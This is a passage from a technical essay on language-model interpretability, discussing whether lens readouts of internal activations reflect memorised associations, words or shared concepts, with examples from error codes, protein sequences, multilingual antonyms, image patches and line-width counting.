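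Exit code 137 allows a further test because its meaning has parts. On Linux, when a signal ends a program, the shell reports 128 plus the number of the signal. Signal 9 kills a program immediately, and

137 = 128 + 9

People who run software in containers often see exit code 137, usually because a program used too much memory, so a model may well have memorised it. Code 152 is much rarer. It is 128 + 24, and signal 24 means that the program exceeded its limit on processor time. A model that had only memorised common codes might produce "killed" for 137 but nothing sensible for 152, while one that subtracted 128 to find the signal should be able to handle both.

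A lens might show the calculation. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Claude Opus 4.5's J-lens readouts in successively later layers. If a model worked out exit code 152 in the same way, 24 (152 − 128) should appear before any word about processor time. A model can't work out from the number 137 alone that a process ran out of memory, so "memory" in a readout for that code would suggest a remembered association.

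If researchers looked for labels with a sparse autoencoder instead, they would be more likely to miss those for rare codes. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training data. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet they found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary. A model could therefore understand both 404 and 152 even if the dictionary had a feature only for 404.

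### How digits become tokens

Whether a model receives 404 as one token depends on its tokenizer. OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer keeps up to three digits together, so 404 is a single token, while Google's Gemma models split every number into separate digits. The J-lens returned 21, 42 and 49 as whole entries, so at least some two-digit numbers must be single tokens in Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show whether 404 is.

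If 404 is a single token, the model can attach the meaning "not found" to it, almost as it would to a word, and even an early layer could look that meaning up at that position. The lens would then also have a vector for 404, and it might return related codes such as 403 and 500, as "shark" brought up "whale" and "submarine". Those codes would show that the model had recognised a family of codes, but not that it had represented what 404 means.

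If the digits of an error code such as 404 are separate tokens, the full meaning isn't available until the last one. The first 4 indicates at most a client error, since that is what all codes from 400 to 499 have in common, and "40" still leaves ten possibilities. Attention heads can combine all three digits only at the final 4. A researcher who reads activations only at the first digit will therefore miss any label for the specific code, and averaging over all three positions will dilute it.

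Even tokenizers that group digits split longer codes. Windows records a successful login as event 4624 and a failed one as event 4625. A tokenizer that takes three digits at a time from the left turns these into "462" followed by "4" or "5", so only the last token distinguishes success from failure, and that digit means something else in almost every other context. A model has to combine the two tokens to get the meaning, and it may represent the result most clearly at a later position, such as the end of the line.

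Many log identifiers have no meaning to decode. A randomly generated request number only links lines that belong to the same request, so a model can usefully represent only that the number has appeared before. Such identifiers would make a good control for any study of error codes. If a lens produced fitting words for them as often as for 404, those words would reflect the surrounding log rather than the code.

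### The green fluorescent protein

The protein in Gurnee and colleagues' example comes from the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria*, and biologists call it avGFP. It is a chain of 238 amino acids that glows green under blue or ultraviolet light. Researchers attach it to other proteins to see where those proteins go inside a cell, so its sequence appears in many papers, patents and databases.

According to Anthropic's account of the Jacobian-lens reading, the J-space contained the protein's biological function when Claude read the raw letters. This requires more than recognising the type of text. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had earlier studied a DNA-sequence feature whose meaning they could define by a set of tokens, and a word such as "protein" in a readout might require little more than that. To identify the function, the model must have connected this sequence, or similar ones, with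 that function.

Green fluorescent protein is named after its function, so a model that has memorized only the name of this sequence will also produce the right words for what it does. With most proteins, one could at least ask whether a readout gives the name or the function.

The position of the oracle-lens reading is more revealing. Gurnee and colleagues applied the oracle at the letters "ft", which stand for the amino acids phenylalanine and threonine. In the standard sequence these two are neighbours only once, in eighth and ninth place:

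MSKGEEL**FT**GVVPILVELDG…

If the prompt gives the sequence from its beginning, the model had read nine of the 238 amino acids. There are 20⁹, or 512 billion, possible strings of nine amino acids, so nine letters can be enough to identify a well-known protein. The model couldn't have worked out from those letters that the protein glows, because the light-emitting part forms from amino acids 65 to 67, which the model hadn't reached. I think any mention of fluorescence at that position would almost have to come from memory, either of avGFP itself or of the many engineered versions that begin nearly the same way.

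This argument applies to the oracle reading on Haiku 4.5. Recognition would be more plausible for a Jacobian-lens reading further along the chain, because the model would have processed more of the structure. Reading every position would help distinguish recall from recognition. A label that appears within the first ten amino acids and stays at the same strength would suggest recall, while one that strengthens as the model reaches the light-emitting part would suggest that this part matters.

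### Separating recall from recognition

Testing altered and unfamiliar sequences would distinguish between the explanations better than any further reading of avGFP. The table lists some candidate sequences and the reading each explanation predicts, assuming the prompt contains only the sequence's letters.

| Sequence | Does it glow? | If the model recalls avGFP | If the model recognises the function |
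|---|---|---|---|
| avGFP with the glycine at position 67 changed to alanine | No | Fluorescence | No fluorescence |
| A fluorescent protein from a coral, with fewer than a third of its amino acids in common with avGFP | Yes | No label, unless it has memorised this sequence too | Fluorescence |
| A distantly related fluorescent protein first published after the model's training | Yes | No label | Fluorescence |
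| The letters of avGFP in random order | No | No label | No label |

The test in the first row is informative mainly if the label weakens. The glycine at position 67 is essential for the light-emitting part to form, so a model whose label weakened after this single change would have shown an impressive grasp of the chemistry. If the label stayed, the model might still have learned more than a memorised string. Biologists often identify a protein by comparing it with known sequences, and that method would also match the broken version to the green fluorescent protein. A model could similarly recognise the protein family without noticing that this version doesn't work.

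Tokenization complicates the same test. Token boundaries in an amino-acid sequence follow common letter combinations rather than biology, so changing one letter can regroup the letters around it. The model would then receive several unfamiliar tokens in place of one, and that alone might weaken the label. Researchers should therefore compare the broken version with one that has a harmless change nearby and disrupts the tokens to a similar degree.

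Distant relatives of avGFP are more informative. Coral fluorescent proteins fold into the same barrel shape and form their light-emitting part in a similar way, although most of their amino acids differ. Several are widely used in laboratories and may be in the training data, so a protein published after training would be the strongest test. If the lens returned words about fluorescence for that protein's sequence but not for a shuffled copy, the model would have learned a regularity that holds across the family, not just memorized one famous sequence.

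Researchers can test for memorisation without a lens by giving the model the first part of a sequence and asking it to write the rest. A model that can reproduce most of the remaining 229 amino acids of avGFP has memorised it. Researchers could run this test on several hundred famous and obscure proteins, and also read the lens on each. If labels appear only for sequences the model can complete, recall is the likely explanation. Correct labels on sequences it can't complete would be evidence of recognition, especially for proteins whose names don't describe their function.

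## Words or shared concepts

Researchers have decoded English words from models' internal states as the models processed drawings, buggy programs and protein sequences. The model may hold something close to those words, or it may hold concepts that belong to no language and come out as words because a lens can return only tokens. On either view the model has a label for the input, and the disagreement is over what kind of thing that label is. The forced-vocabulary objection is that there may be no label at all.

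On the word account, a model that answers a Chinese question about size represents the English word "big" in its middle layers, computes with that word and translates the result. On the shared-concept account, the middle layers represent bigness with the same direction whether the input is English, Chinese or a photograph of an elephant, and the model selects a language only near the output.

| Test | If the label is a word | If the label is a shared concept |
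|---|---|---|
| Give the model the same content in two languages or formats | The representations match only once the model has translated one of them | They match in the middle layers, whatever they decode to |
| Use a model with no dominant language | Readouts still show the words of some language | The match remains, but no language dominates the readouts |
| Change the label through a translation of the word | Only words of the model's working language have much effect | The word from any language will do |
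| Set a task that depends on something without a name | The model needs a paraphrase, or fails | The model copes, and the lens returns nothing sensible |

An intermediate possibility is that the model uses the same concepts across languages, but their directions lie nearest to words in the main training language because the model had to produce those words most often.

### English words on the way to Chinese ones

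The earliest of this evidence concerns multilingual text. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, an open model that Meta trained mostly on English. They gave it simple tasks in other languages, such as repeating or translating a word. In the middle layers, the activations were closer to the unembedding vectors of English tokens than to those of the language the model was about to write. But the prompts were artificial, and the finding covers only one model.

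Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, extended the idea to ordinary text and to inputs that aren't language. They took the name from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that a region of the temporal lobe combines what the brain knows from sight, hearing and other sources. Their hypothesis has two parts. The first is that inputs with the same meaning have similar representations:

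sim(h(x), h(x′)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

Here x could be an English sentence, x′ its Chinese translation and u an unrelated Chinese sentence. h is the activation at the last token, and sim is the cosine similarity. The second part is that the dominant language of the training data anchors this shared space. After a Chinese prefix that means "This paper is so hard to", the logit lens should give

p("write" | h) > p("写" | h)

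in the middle layers, although the model is about to output 写, the Chinese for "write".

The first prediction held on 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Representations of translations were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. To test the second prediction, Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia through Llama 3. In the early layers, neither the Chinese token nor its English translation had a probability above chance. After layer 17, the English token was clearly more probable than the Chinese one, which caught up only at layer 31, near the end of the model.

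The English word in this test is a translation of the next Chinese word, so it is a prediction rather than a label for the input, as "face" is for a drawing. The test still shows that a middle layer can decode to a language that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and labels could also appear in such a language.

English has no special role in this. Wu and colleagues also tested Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, and found the reverse pattern, with its middle layers leaning towards Chinese when it processed English. This fits the word account if the working language is whichever one dominated the model's training, but it fits the intermediate position equally well.

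BLOOM is a better test of the two accounts because its training languages are fairly balanced. Translations still had similar representations in its middle layers, but no language dominated the readouts, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. The shared-concept account predicts this pattern. However, Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM in general, so the symbols may only show that the lens failed. The similarity between translations is the more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on a lens.

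Studies of individual neurons support the idea of shared concepts. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work that sorted neurons by whether they serve one language or several. Newer generations of models had a larger proportion of shared neurons, and switching these off did disproportionately more damage than switching off neurons that serve only one language. If a model translated everything into English first, we would expect switching off English neurons to do the most damage.

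Some features also decode to several languages. The Sonnet 4.5 feature for numerical limits promotes forms of "limit" in more than one language, much as the "eyes" feature is active on prose about eyes in several. In an English transcript where Claude Opus 4.5 had recognised fabricated search results, Gurnee and colleagues found the Chinese character for "fake" in the J-lens readout beside "fake", "fraud" and "injection". This suggests that the model was not working purely in English. But translations may have similar J-lens vectors, in which case a direction for the English word alone would also raise the Chinese word's rank. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the "limit" feature promotes the foreign words more strongly than the J-lens vector for English "limit" does.

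### Changing a Chinese answer through English words

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens returned "opposite", then "big" and "bigger" along with 大. The word "Chinese" also appeared, which could be how the model keeps track of the language it has to answer in.

The experimenters then exchanged the amounts of the J-lens vectors for "big" and "long" in the activation, did the same for "bigger" and "longer", and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). They had altered only directions identified through English words, and the later layers turned the altered content into correct Chinese. The English readout is therefore more than a by-product of training on English text.

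It is tempting to conclude that Claude works out the antonym in English. But the swap would also succeed if the model had a direction for bigness that belongs to no language, and the averaging in the J-lens shows why. Suppose that a language-free direction for bigness raises the score of "big" by 1 in English contexts and the score of 大 by 1 in Chinese ones, and that nine in ten of the contexts are English. The averaged effects are then

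- "big": 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- 大: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The lens would rank "big" above 大 even on a Chinese prompt, although the direction isn't specific to any language. The J-lens vector for "big" would point along this shared direction, so a swap using that vector would change the concept itself, and the later layers would express the new concept in Chinese.

Researchers could help settle the question by reversing the experiment: asking for the antonym of "small" in English and swapping the vectors for 大 and 长 in the same layers. If the model changed its answer from "big" to "long", the Chinese and English vectors would both act on the same concept. If only the English vectors changed the answer, whether the prompt was in Chinese or English, the word account would have much stronger support.

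### Sums and programs

The same question arises in arithmetic, without a foreign language, because the number 3 has a digit, an English name and a value. Wu and colleagues compared sums written in digits, such as "5+3", with sums written in words. Exact translations ("five plus three") had similar representations in Llama 3, which isn't surprising, because the vectors for "5" and "five" are already close. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", which has the same value, than to sums with other values.

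This suggests that the model represents a sum's value separately from its symbols, but it may only be representing the rough size of the numbers. Sums with the same value tend to contain numbers of similar size, whereas two randomly chosen sums can be as different as 5+3 and 80+9. Comparing sums whose values differ by 1 would show whether the representation is specific to the exact value.

A second test used prefixes such as "8=5+", which the model should complete with 3. Before reaching the digit, the activations passed through the region that holds the unembedding vectors of English number words. But "three" and "3" had about the same log probability until around layer 25, after which the digit became more likely. On Chinese text, the English word had been well ahead. Llama 3's training data contains a great many digits, so the model may rely little on English as an intermediate step in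 predicting them.

Longer sums also produce intermediate results. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the values 21, 42 and 49 appear in order in Claude Opus 4.5's readouts. All three rise together after the first third of the layers and separate around layer 71. The first two reach the top about eight layers apart, and 49 reaches it only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the order by transplanting activations between runs, which affected the calculation at the same depths.

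Only numerals appear on this path. But when the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 silently calculate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-lens returned "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". Two examples from two models aren't enough to explain why one calculation used numerals and the other used words. The format may depend on what the model might have to write, since the first prompt requires digits, while the second is in prose and doesn't require the model to write the result.

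The survey also mentions a study of multi-digit arithmetic that found discrete states forming in the hidden activations. These states need not correspond to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, which would explain why their swaps of number words worked so poorly. If the J-lens vectors for numbers are misaligned instead, "seven" in a readout is only the nearest available word for a quantity the model represents in some other way.

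Computer code gave a result closer to the one for Chinese. While Llama 3 read programs, its middle layers tended to decode to plain English for what came next, in words the program's syntax wouldn't allow. These words are also predictions, so they don't show that the model labels what it has already read. But they suggest that it represents the next step of a program partly by its purpose before it selects the symbols.

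Wu and colleagues also used English words to steer activations in the shared space while the model processed other types of input, including arithmetic, and the outputs changed as predicted. This supports a common format for different inputs, but like the antonym swap, it can't establish whether the English directions represent words or are just the closest available way to steer something more general.

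### Rules that have no name

Every number in arithmetic has a name, but a rule that the model picks up from examples isn't named in the prompt and sometimes has no name in the language. The two accounts therefore differ more on these rules than on arithmetic.

To complete the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, early →" with "late", a model has to infer that each pair consists of opposites. Researchers can extract the activation at the last arrow, or the average output of a few attention heads there, and add it to the model's activations on a prompt that contains only "tall →". If the model answers "short", the extracted direction is enough to specify the task without any examples. Such directions are called task vectors or function vectors.

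Gurnee and colleagues report that earlier studies found such vectors can be interpreted as words from the vocabulary, and that a small number of attention heads carry them between token positions. These heads sit at about the same depth as the heads that distribute J-space content. In the example, a vector that decoded to "opposite" would be an internal label in the strict sense, since that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The "opposite" in the Chinese experiment is weaker evidence because that prompt asked for an antonym, so the readout may only be a translation of the request.

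A task's name can appear in the readout even if the model doesn't use that name to carry out the task. A task vector has to hold enough information to turn "tall" into "short" and "early" into "late", and the part that points towards "opposite" could be a small addition to that information. Researchers could split the vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then test which one still makes the model carry out the task.

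Abstract patterns go a step further. Imagine a prompt made of invented words:

```
dax wug dax
tiv lom tiv
pel rond
```

The next word should be "pel", because each line ends with the word it began with. Nothing about the words themselves helps, so the model has to represent their roles. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B finds rules of this general kind and identified three types of attention head that work in sequence:

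1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn each token into a variable based on how it relates to the other tokens. In the example, "dax" and "tiv" would both become A, and "wug" and "lom" would become B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. After A B A and A B A, the next variable in A B is A.
3. In the late layers, retrieval heads look up which token A stands for on the current line, and the model predicts "pel".

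In the pattern A B A, A is a variable meaning something like "whatever stood first on this line", and English has no word for it. If the label had to be a word, the model would need a substitute such as "first" or "same". A J-lens reading of the middle layers could check for one. The same few words might appear on every prompt with this pattern, whatever invented words the prompt contained. Or the readout might be meaningless in those layers while a probe still found the variable, which would be good evidence for a concept without a name.

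*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* bears on whether such variables depend on language. This 2026 follow-up trained networks from scratch on an abstract sequence task similar to the one in which Yang and colleagues had found the three types of head. Networks with a small vocabulary and few rules first relied on simple token statistics, then developed symbolic mechanisms with further training. This resembled grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has learned to fit its training examples. Architecture did not affect whether the mechanisms appeared.

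These networks learned their variables from abstract sequences, without a human language. This makes it hard to defend the strongest version of the word account, that a model can reason abstractly only with words. A weaker version could still be true, in which a model that has learned a language uses its words wherever they fit and nameless variables only where they don't.

### Reading image patches as words

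Photographs are very different from text, but many vision-language models process them by adding an image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector. A small network, the projector, then maps these vectors into the space the language model uses for word embeddings. The language model processes each patch as it would a token, although no entry in its vocabulary corresponds to the patch.

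The logit lens shows which words a patch comes to resemble. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied it to patches inside human-annotated objects. Patches on a plate decoded to nothing useful in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. The question came after the image, so it can't have suggested these words. They meet the definition of an internal label as long as the model isn't about to output them.

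Other patches decode to punctuation or function words. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens returned tokens such as ",", "a" and "in" for patches in layers 26 to 28. The researchers attribute this to a strong, grammar-related direction that text inputs share and that also distorts the patches. When they removed it, patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck", which matched what the patches showed, so the visual content had been present before the removal.

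Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that the fault lies with the logit lens itself, which suits only the end of the model and uses reference vectors that stand for single tokens out of context. Their method instead compares an image patch with words as the model represents them within a sentence. They ran 2.99 million image captions through the language model and stored the words' activations at eight depths. For any patch, the method finds the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and returns the words and captions they came from. For a patch on a church tower, it might return "clocks", as used in "large tower with clocks".

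GPT-5 judged the output of this method, the logit lens and a third decoder, which uses the model's input embeddings. It was given the image, with the patch marked, and the top five words from each decoder. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested, 68% of patches were interpretable with the new method, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially, though far from perfectly, with those of human annotators.

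The choice of decoder explains why the early layers seemed uninformative. In a controlled set of nine models, the logit lens made fewer than a quarter of the patches interpretable in the lower layers, while the new method made 60% to 85% interpretable at every depth in almost all of the models. The tuned lens didn't improve on the logit lens. For one picture containing the written word "couch", the new method returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato", apparently as the next word in "couch potato".

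The headline figure should be read with some caution because the judge also accepted words that described something elsewhere in the image, and captions of everyday photographs are full of words that would fit many others. When Krojer and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the stored activations, the share of interpretable patches in three of the models fell only from about 72% to 58%. Because the share changed so little, it can't be used to judge how precise the descriptions are. The rate at which the judge accepts words from the wrong image would be a useful baseline. The results also vary between models, with two larger ones (32 and 34 billion parameters) reaching only 33% to 35%.

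The most revealing result is that, even at the input of the language model, patches resembled text activations from layers 8 to 16 more than they resembled the input embeddings of words. A patch therefore looks more like a word whose meaning the model has already worked out from context than like a word it has just received. This favours a shared format for meaning over word-by-word translation, because we would expect a projector that had learned to translate patches into words to produce something closer to the input embeddings.

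The result doesn't depend on the image encoder having learned from captions, since the patches were also interpretable with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text. The projector had learned from captions, however, so it could have supplied some of the alignment with words. Krojer and colleagues found that even a linear projector worked, and a linear projector is less able to create that alignment itself. They didn't test whether these readings affect the text the model generates about an image.

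### Word directions in models that never read text

Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran a stricter test, without captions, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They asked whether different models arrange their J-lens vectors in the same way. They computed the vectors for language models, vision-language models and image classifiers, then used a subset of the words to fit a rotation from one model's vectors to another's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can line up two sets of vectors only if their arrangement is already similar. They then applied the rotation to words they had left out of the fit.

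In one experiment, researchers took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. They rotated it into the image side of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and added it to the patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant. When they put two dogs side by side and changed only one half, the model reported the new animal in that half alone in 92% of tests, averaged over four language models and 24 pairs of objects. It almost never did so without the change.

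Simply pushing the model towards the word "elephant" could explain its answer about the animal, but not its answers about the animal's attributes. When Murphy and Brostow asked ten questions that didn't name the object, the answers shifted to fit the new object in 74% of cases, compared with 17% to 21% when they introduced the object through added text. The imported direction seems to carry some of the model's associations with the object, as we would expect if it represented a concept.

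Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so the researchers also tested 19 classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and have never processed text. Adding a language model's rotated vector to the patches raised the odds of the matching category about twentyfold relative to the other categories. Adding a classifier's vector to a language model also made the corresponding word more likely. The effect appeared in both directions for all 437 pairings, and it almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words before fitting the rotation.

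The match is only partial. On a logarithmic scale, the imported vectors had 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, so the rotation often led to the right group of categories but not the exact one. The target ranked above its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

Even so, a network that had processed only pixels arranged "dog" and "elephant" somewhat as a text model does. This is easier to explain if both networks have learned how things in the world resemble one another than if the arrangement is a fact about words. But people chose the classifier's 1,000 categories, and each has a name, so the classifier had learned to tell apart things that people already had words for.

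### Why the readable format is verbal

Whether its internal labels are words or shared concepts, a language model holds much of its content in a form that decodes easily to words. Gurnee and colleagues consider three possible explanations: the model's outputs are words, its inputs are mostly words, or the method can find nothing else.

The first reason is that a language model acts only by producing tokens, so a format already close to the vocabulary leaves less for the later layers to translate. That format also lets the model report the content when asked. People, by contrast, act with their hands as well as their voices, so part of what they hold in mind is a movement or a spatial layout.

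Murphy and Brostow's findings fit this explanation. Vision models that output named categories shared the arrangement of language models, but models such as DINOv2, which learn from images and have no category output, did not. The activations of these models still partly matched those of language models, but their J-lens vectors, computed through an added classifier, matched less well than those of networks with randomised layers. A model's required output may therefore affect how it uses its representations more than what they contain. The relevant property seems to be an output that stands for kinds of things, since a numbered category works as well as a word.

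The second explanation is that words are efficient because they are the model's input as well as its output. A brain has to convert between the different codes of the senses and the muscles, while a language model reads and writes the same tokens and can use one format for both. The Llama and Baichuan results can't separate this explanation from the first, because the language that dominates a model's input in training also dominates its output. The image classifiers can separate them, because their input contains no words and they still shared part of the arrangement. Verbal input therefore isn't necessary for word-like directions, though it may strengthen them.

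The third explanation makes the word labels least significant, because they could come from the J-lens itself. The lens has one vector for each token, so it would produce words even if the model represented everything as pictures. In the Qwen replication, for example, the lens marked puns with a Chinese phrase that happened to be a single token.

However, the model's weights are tuned to J-lens vectors, and not only in the attention heads that copy them. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the next feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, amplifies a given direction. In the middle layers, it amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. There was no such increase for the directions that individual neurons write to.

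Part of that boost may come from the method itself, because the J-lens finds directions that have a large average effect on the output, and a direction that the next block amplifies is more likely to have one. A fairer control would send random output vectors back through the same averaged Jacobian and measure how strongly the model amplifies the results. If the model still amplified J-lens vectors for real words more strongly, the difference would be due to the words rather than the method.

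The same experiment also gives some support to the deflating explanation. In the first of the workspace layers, the SAE features that decode most sharply to words got an even larger boost than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as a sign that the features may lie closer to the directions the model uses, because a feature doesn't have to match a single token. The J-lens vector for "big" would then approximate a direction that is related to the word but not identical to it.

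The three explanations lead to different predictions about models that produce pictures. Gurnee and colleagues predict that if the format depends on the output, language models that can generate images might develop a visual component in their workspace. When such a model reads an ASCII face, it might then hold something like a picture of a face, with the word "face" as only one part of the label.

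*The Narrow Gate* (2024) offers some indirect evidence. It compared how several models represent images and text internally, using 10,000 captioned photographs. The two kinds of representation stayed largely separate in Chameleon and Emu3, which generate images as well as text, but not in LLaVA, a language model with an added image encoder, or in several others. This is what we would expect if a model that has to produce images keeps a separate format for them. However, Chameleon and Emu3, unlike the others, were also trained on both images and text from the start. Testing a model that was trained this way but writes only text would show which difference matters.

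Separate representations also don't show that a model reasons with visual content. Chameleon and Emu3 would be good models for testing this, because they generate images token by token, just as they generate text. A J-lens for such a model would have vectors for image tokens as well as words, so the method would no longer be limited to language. Researchers could swap one object's image-token vectors with another's and ask a question about the object in words. However, a single image token may represent little more than a patch of colour or an edge, so a list of the top ten would be much harder to interpret than "plate", "white" and "round".

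## Tasks that use the label and tasks that do not

A model may use an internal label for one task and not for another. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the input fixed, vary the task and swap the same J-lens vectors each time. The inputs are prose rather than drawings, but one experiment depends on the number of characters in a line, which also keeps the parts of an ASCII drawing aligned.

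### Spanish passages with a French label

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight short passages. The language of each is obvious, but no passage states it. The researchers set several tasks on each passage and, across the tokens of the question, swapped the name of its language for that of another. A Spanish passage gave these results:

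| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with "Spanish" and "French" swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

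Across the eight passages, the swap changed which language the model named and the answers it inferred from that language on nearly every trial, but hardly affected how the model continued the passage or whether it detected a foreign sentence.

The researchers did not insert the words "Franc" or "Victor Hugo", so the later layers must have used the new label to look them up. But the name of the language appeared in the readouts about as often during continuation as during the other tasks, so someone who only read the activations could not have told which tasks depended on the label.

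The swap covered only the question, so the passage kept its Spanish label. The model may have continued the text in Spanish by attending to the unaltered Spanish words. It could have used the same words to name the language but didn't, which shows that the two tasks take their information from different places. Continuation may still use a language label, and swapping the label throughout the passage would be a stricter test.

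The detection task is a weaker test than it looks because the passage contained two languages, so the question tokens may have carried both "Spanish" and "French". Swapping the amounts of the two labels would then leave both present, and a model that relied on them would still detect two languages. Removing "French" altogether would avoid this problem.

A label can also matter at only some depths of the model. In one item from a related experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. The researchers used 63 such items, all of which the model handled correctly under both instructions, and ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept, which means that they removed the part of the activation that lies along it.

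Ablating the "France" label in the late workspace layers (75–92) made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or to avoid naming it. In the early workspace layers (38–54), the same ablation barely changed naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. An equally large change along another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect. The model apparently needs the early label to avoid the name. Ablating only the early layers and testing only naming would have missed this role.

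### How a model counts characters

Text wrapped at a fixed width poses a small spatial problem. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves it. One of their examples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters:

```
Four score and seven years ago our
fathers brought forth on this continent,
```

The first line has 34 characters, which leaves room for six more. The word "fathers" needs eight, including the space before it, so it goes on the next line. A person can see this at a glance, but the model has to add up the lengths of its tokens, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, subtract to find the remaining space, and compare that with the length of the word it predicts will come next. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width tested, from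 15 to 150 characters.

After the first layer, a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the character count. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. The count increases along the curve, and individual features cover overlapping stretches of it, such as counts of roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65.

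The curve allows attention heads to compare two counts by rotating one of them. A circle is a simpler stand-in for the real curve. On it, the vector for n characters is

u(n) = (cos nθ, sin nθ)

Suppose a head turns the vector for the line width w back by d characters, then compares it with the vector for the current count c. The inner product is

u(c) · u(w − d) = cos((w − d − c)θ)

This score is largest when w − c = d, so the head responds most strongly when exactly d characters remain. If θ is 2°, the width is 40 and d is 6, the score is 0.67 after "Four score" (10 characters) and reaches 1 at the end of the first line (34 characters). In Haiku, several heads with different offsets jointly estimate the remaining space. The model represents this estimate and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

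Interventions confirmed that the line breaks depend on the curve. When the researchers removed the curve's dimensions from one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. For a line of 42 characters, they also replaced the count's activation with the average activation for other counts. Replacing it in only the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

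*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up on open models. It found features that peak at particular positions in a line, and that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often left out their role in counting, so a model can rely on a feature for counting even when the feature's description doesn't mention it.

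### When the count becomes a word

Gurnee and colleagues returned to character counts in their 2026 paper on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages of wrapped text and three tasks: continuing the text, stating how many characters a line contains, and giving the first letter of that number. They looked for two-digit numbers, in digits or words, among the top three tokens of the J-lens readout. Then they swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, at every position in the prompt. For one passage, they found:

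| Task | Positions with a number in the readout | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the wrapped text | 0 | Line break in about the right column | No change |
| State the number of characters | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | F | S |

The other passages followed the same pattern. The model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers were almost absent from the readouts when it wrapped text, moderately common when it had to state the count, and most common when it had to find the first letter. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the line breaks.

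The first-letter question is the best example of an internal label here, because the count appears in neither the passage nor the answer. But it is a coarse test, since F would be correct for any count in the forties or fifties. The direct question gives a more precise answer, though the model answered 65 when the swap had replaced 46 with 66. J-lens readouts of line lengths often include neighbouring numbers, so the swap may have moved a cluster of values and led the model to output one slightly off centre.

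The unchanged line breaks add little to what the readouts already showed. If no number vector is active, the swap exchanges two amounts close to zero, so later layers receive almost the same input as before. The Spanish passages are stronger evidence that a label can go unused, because the label was active there and still made no difference to the continuation. Researchers could make the line-width test equally strong by adding a number such as "sixty" while the model wraps text, at the strength it reaches when the model has to state the count. The line break should still stay in the same place.

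Together, the two papers suggest that a model can use the same count in two formats, as a position along a curve when it wraps text and as something closer to a number word when it answers a question about the count. The evidence for the curve comes from Haiku 3.5 and the evidence for the number words from Sonnet 4.5, so this interpretation depends on the two models counting in similar ways. The researchers also don't know what brings the count into the J-space when a question requires it.

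The eyes feature that Tarng and colleagues found is sensitive to the number of characters in each line, and the model might likewise track the layout of an ASCII drawing without putting it into words. The model could therefore be using position even if a readout contains no words about it. The number words also appeared only when a question required them, so a label for a drawing might not appear until someone asks about the drawing.

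### Properties that appear when the question needs them

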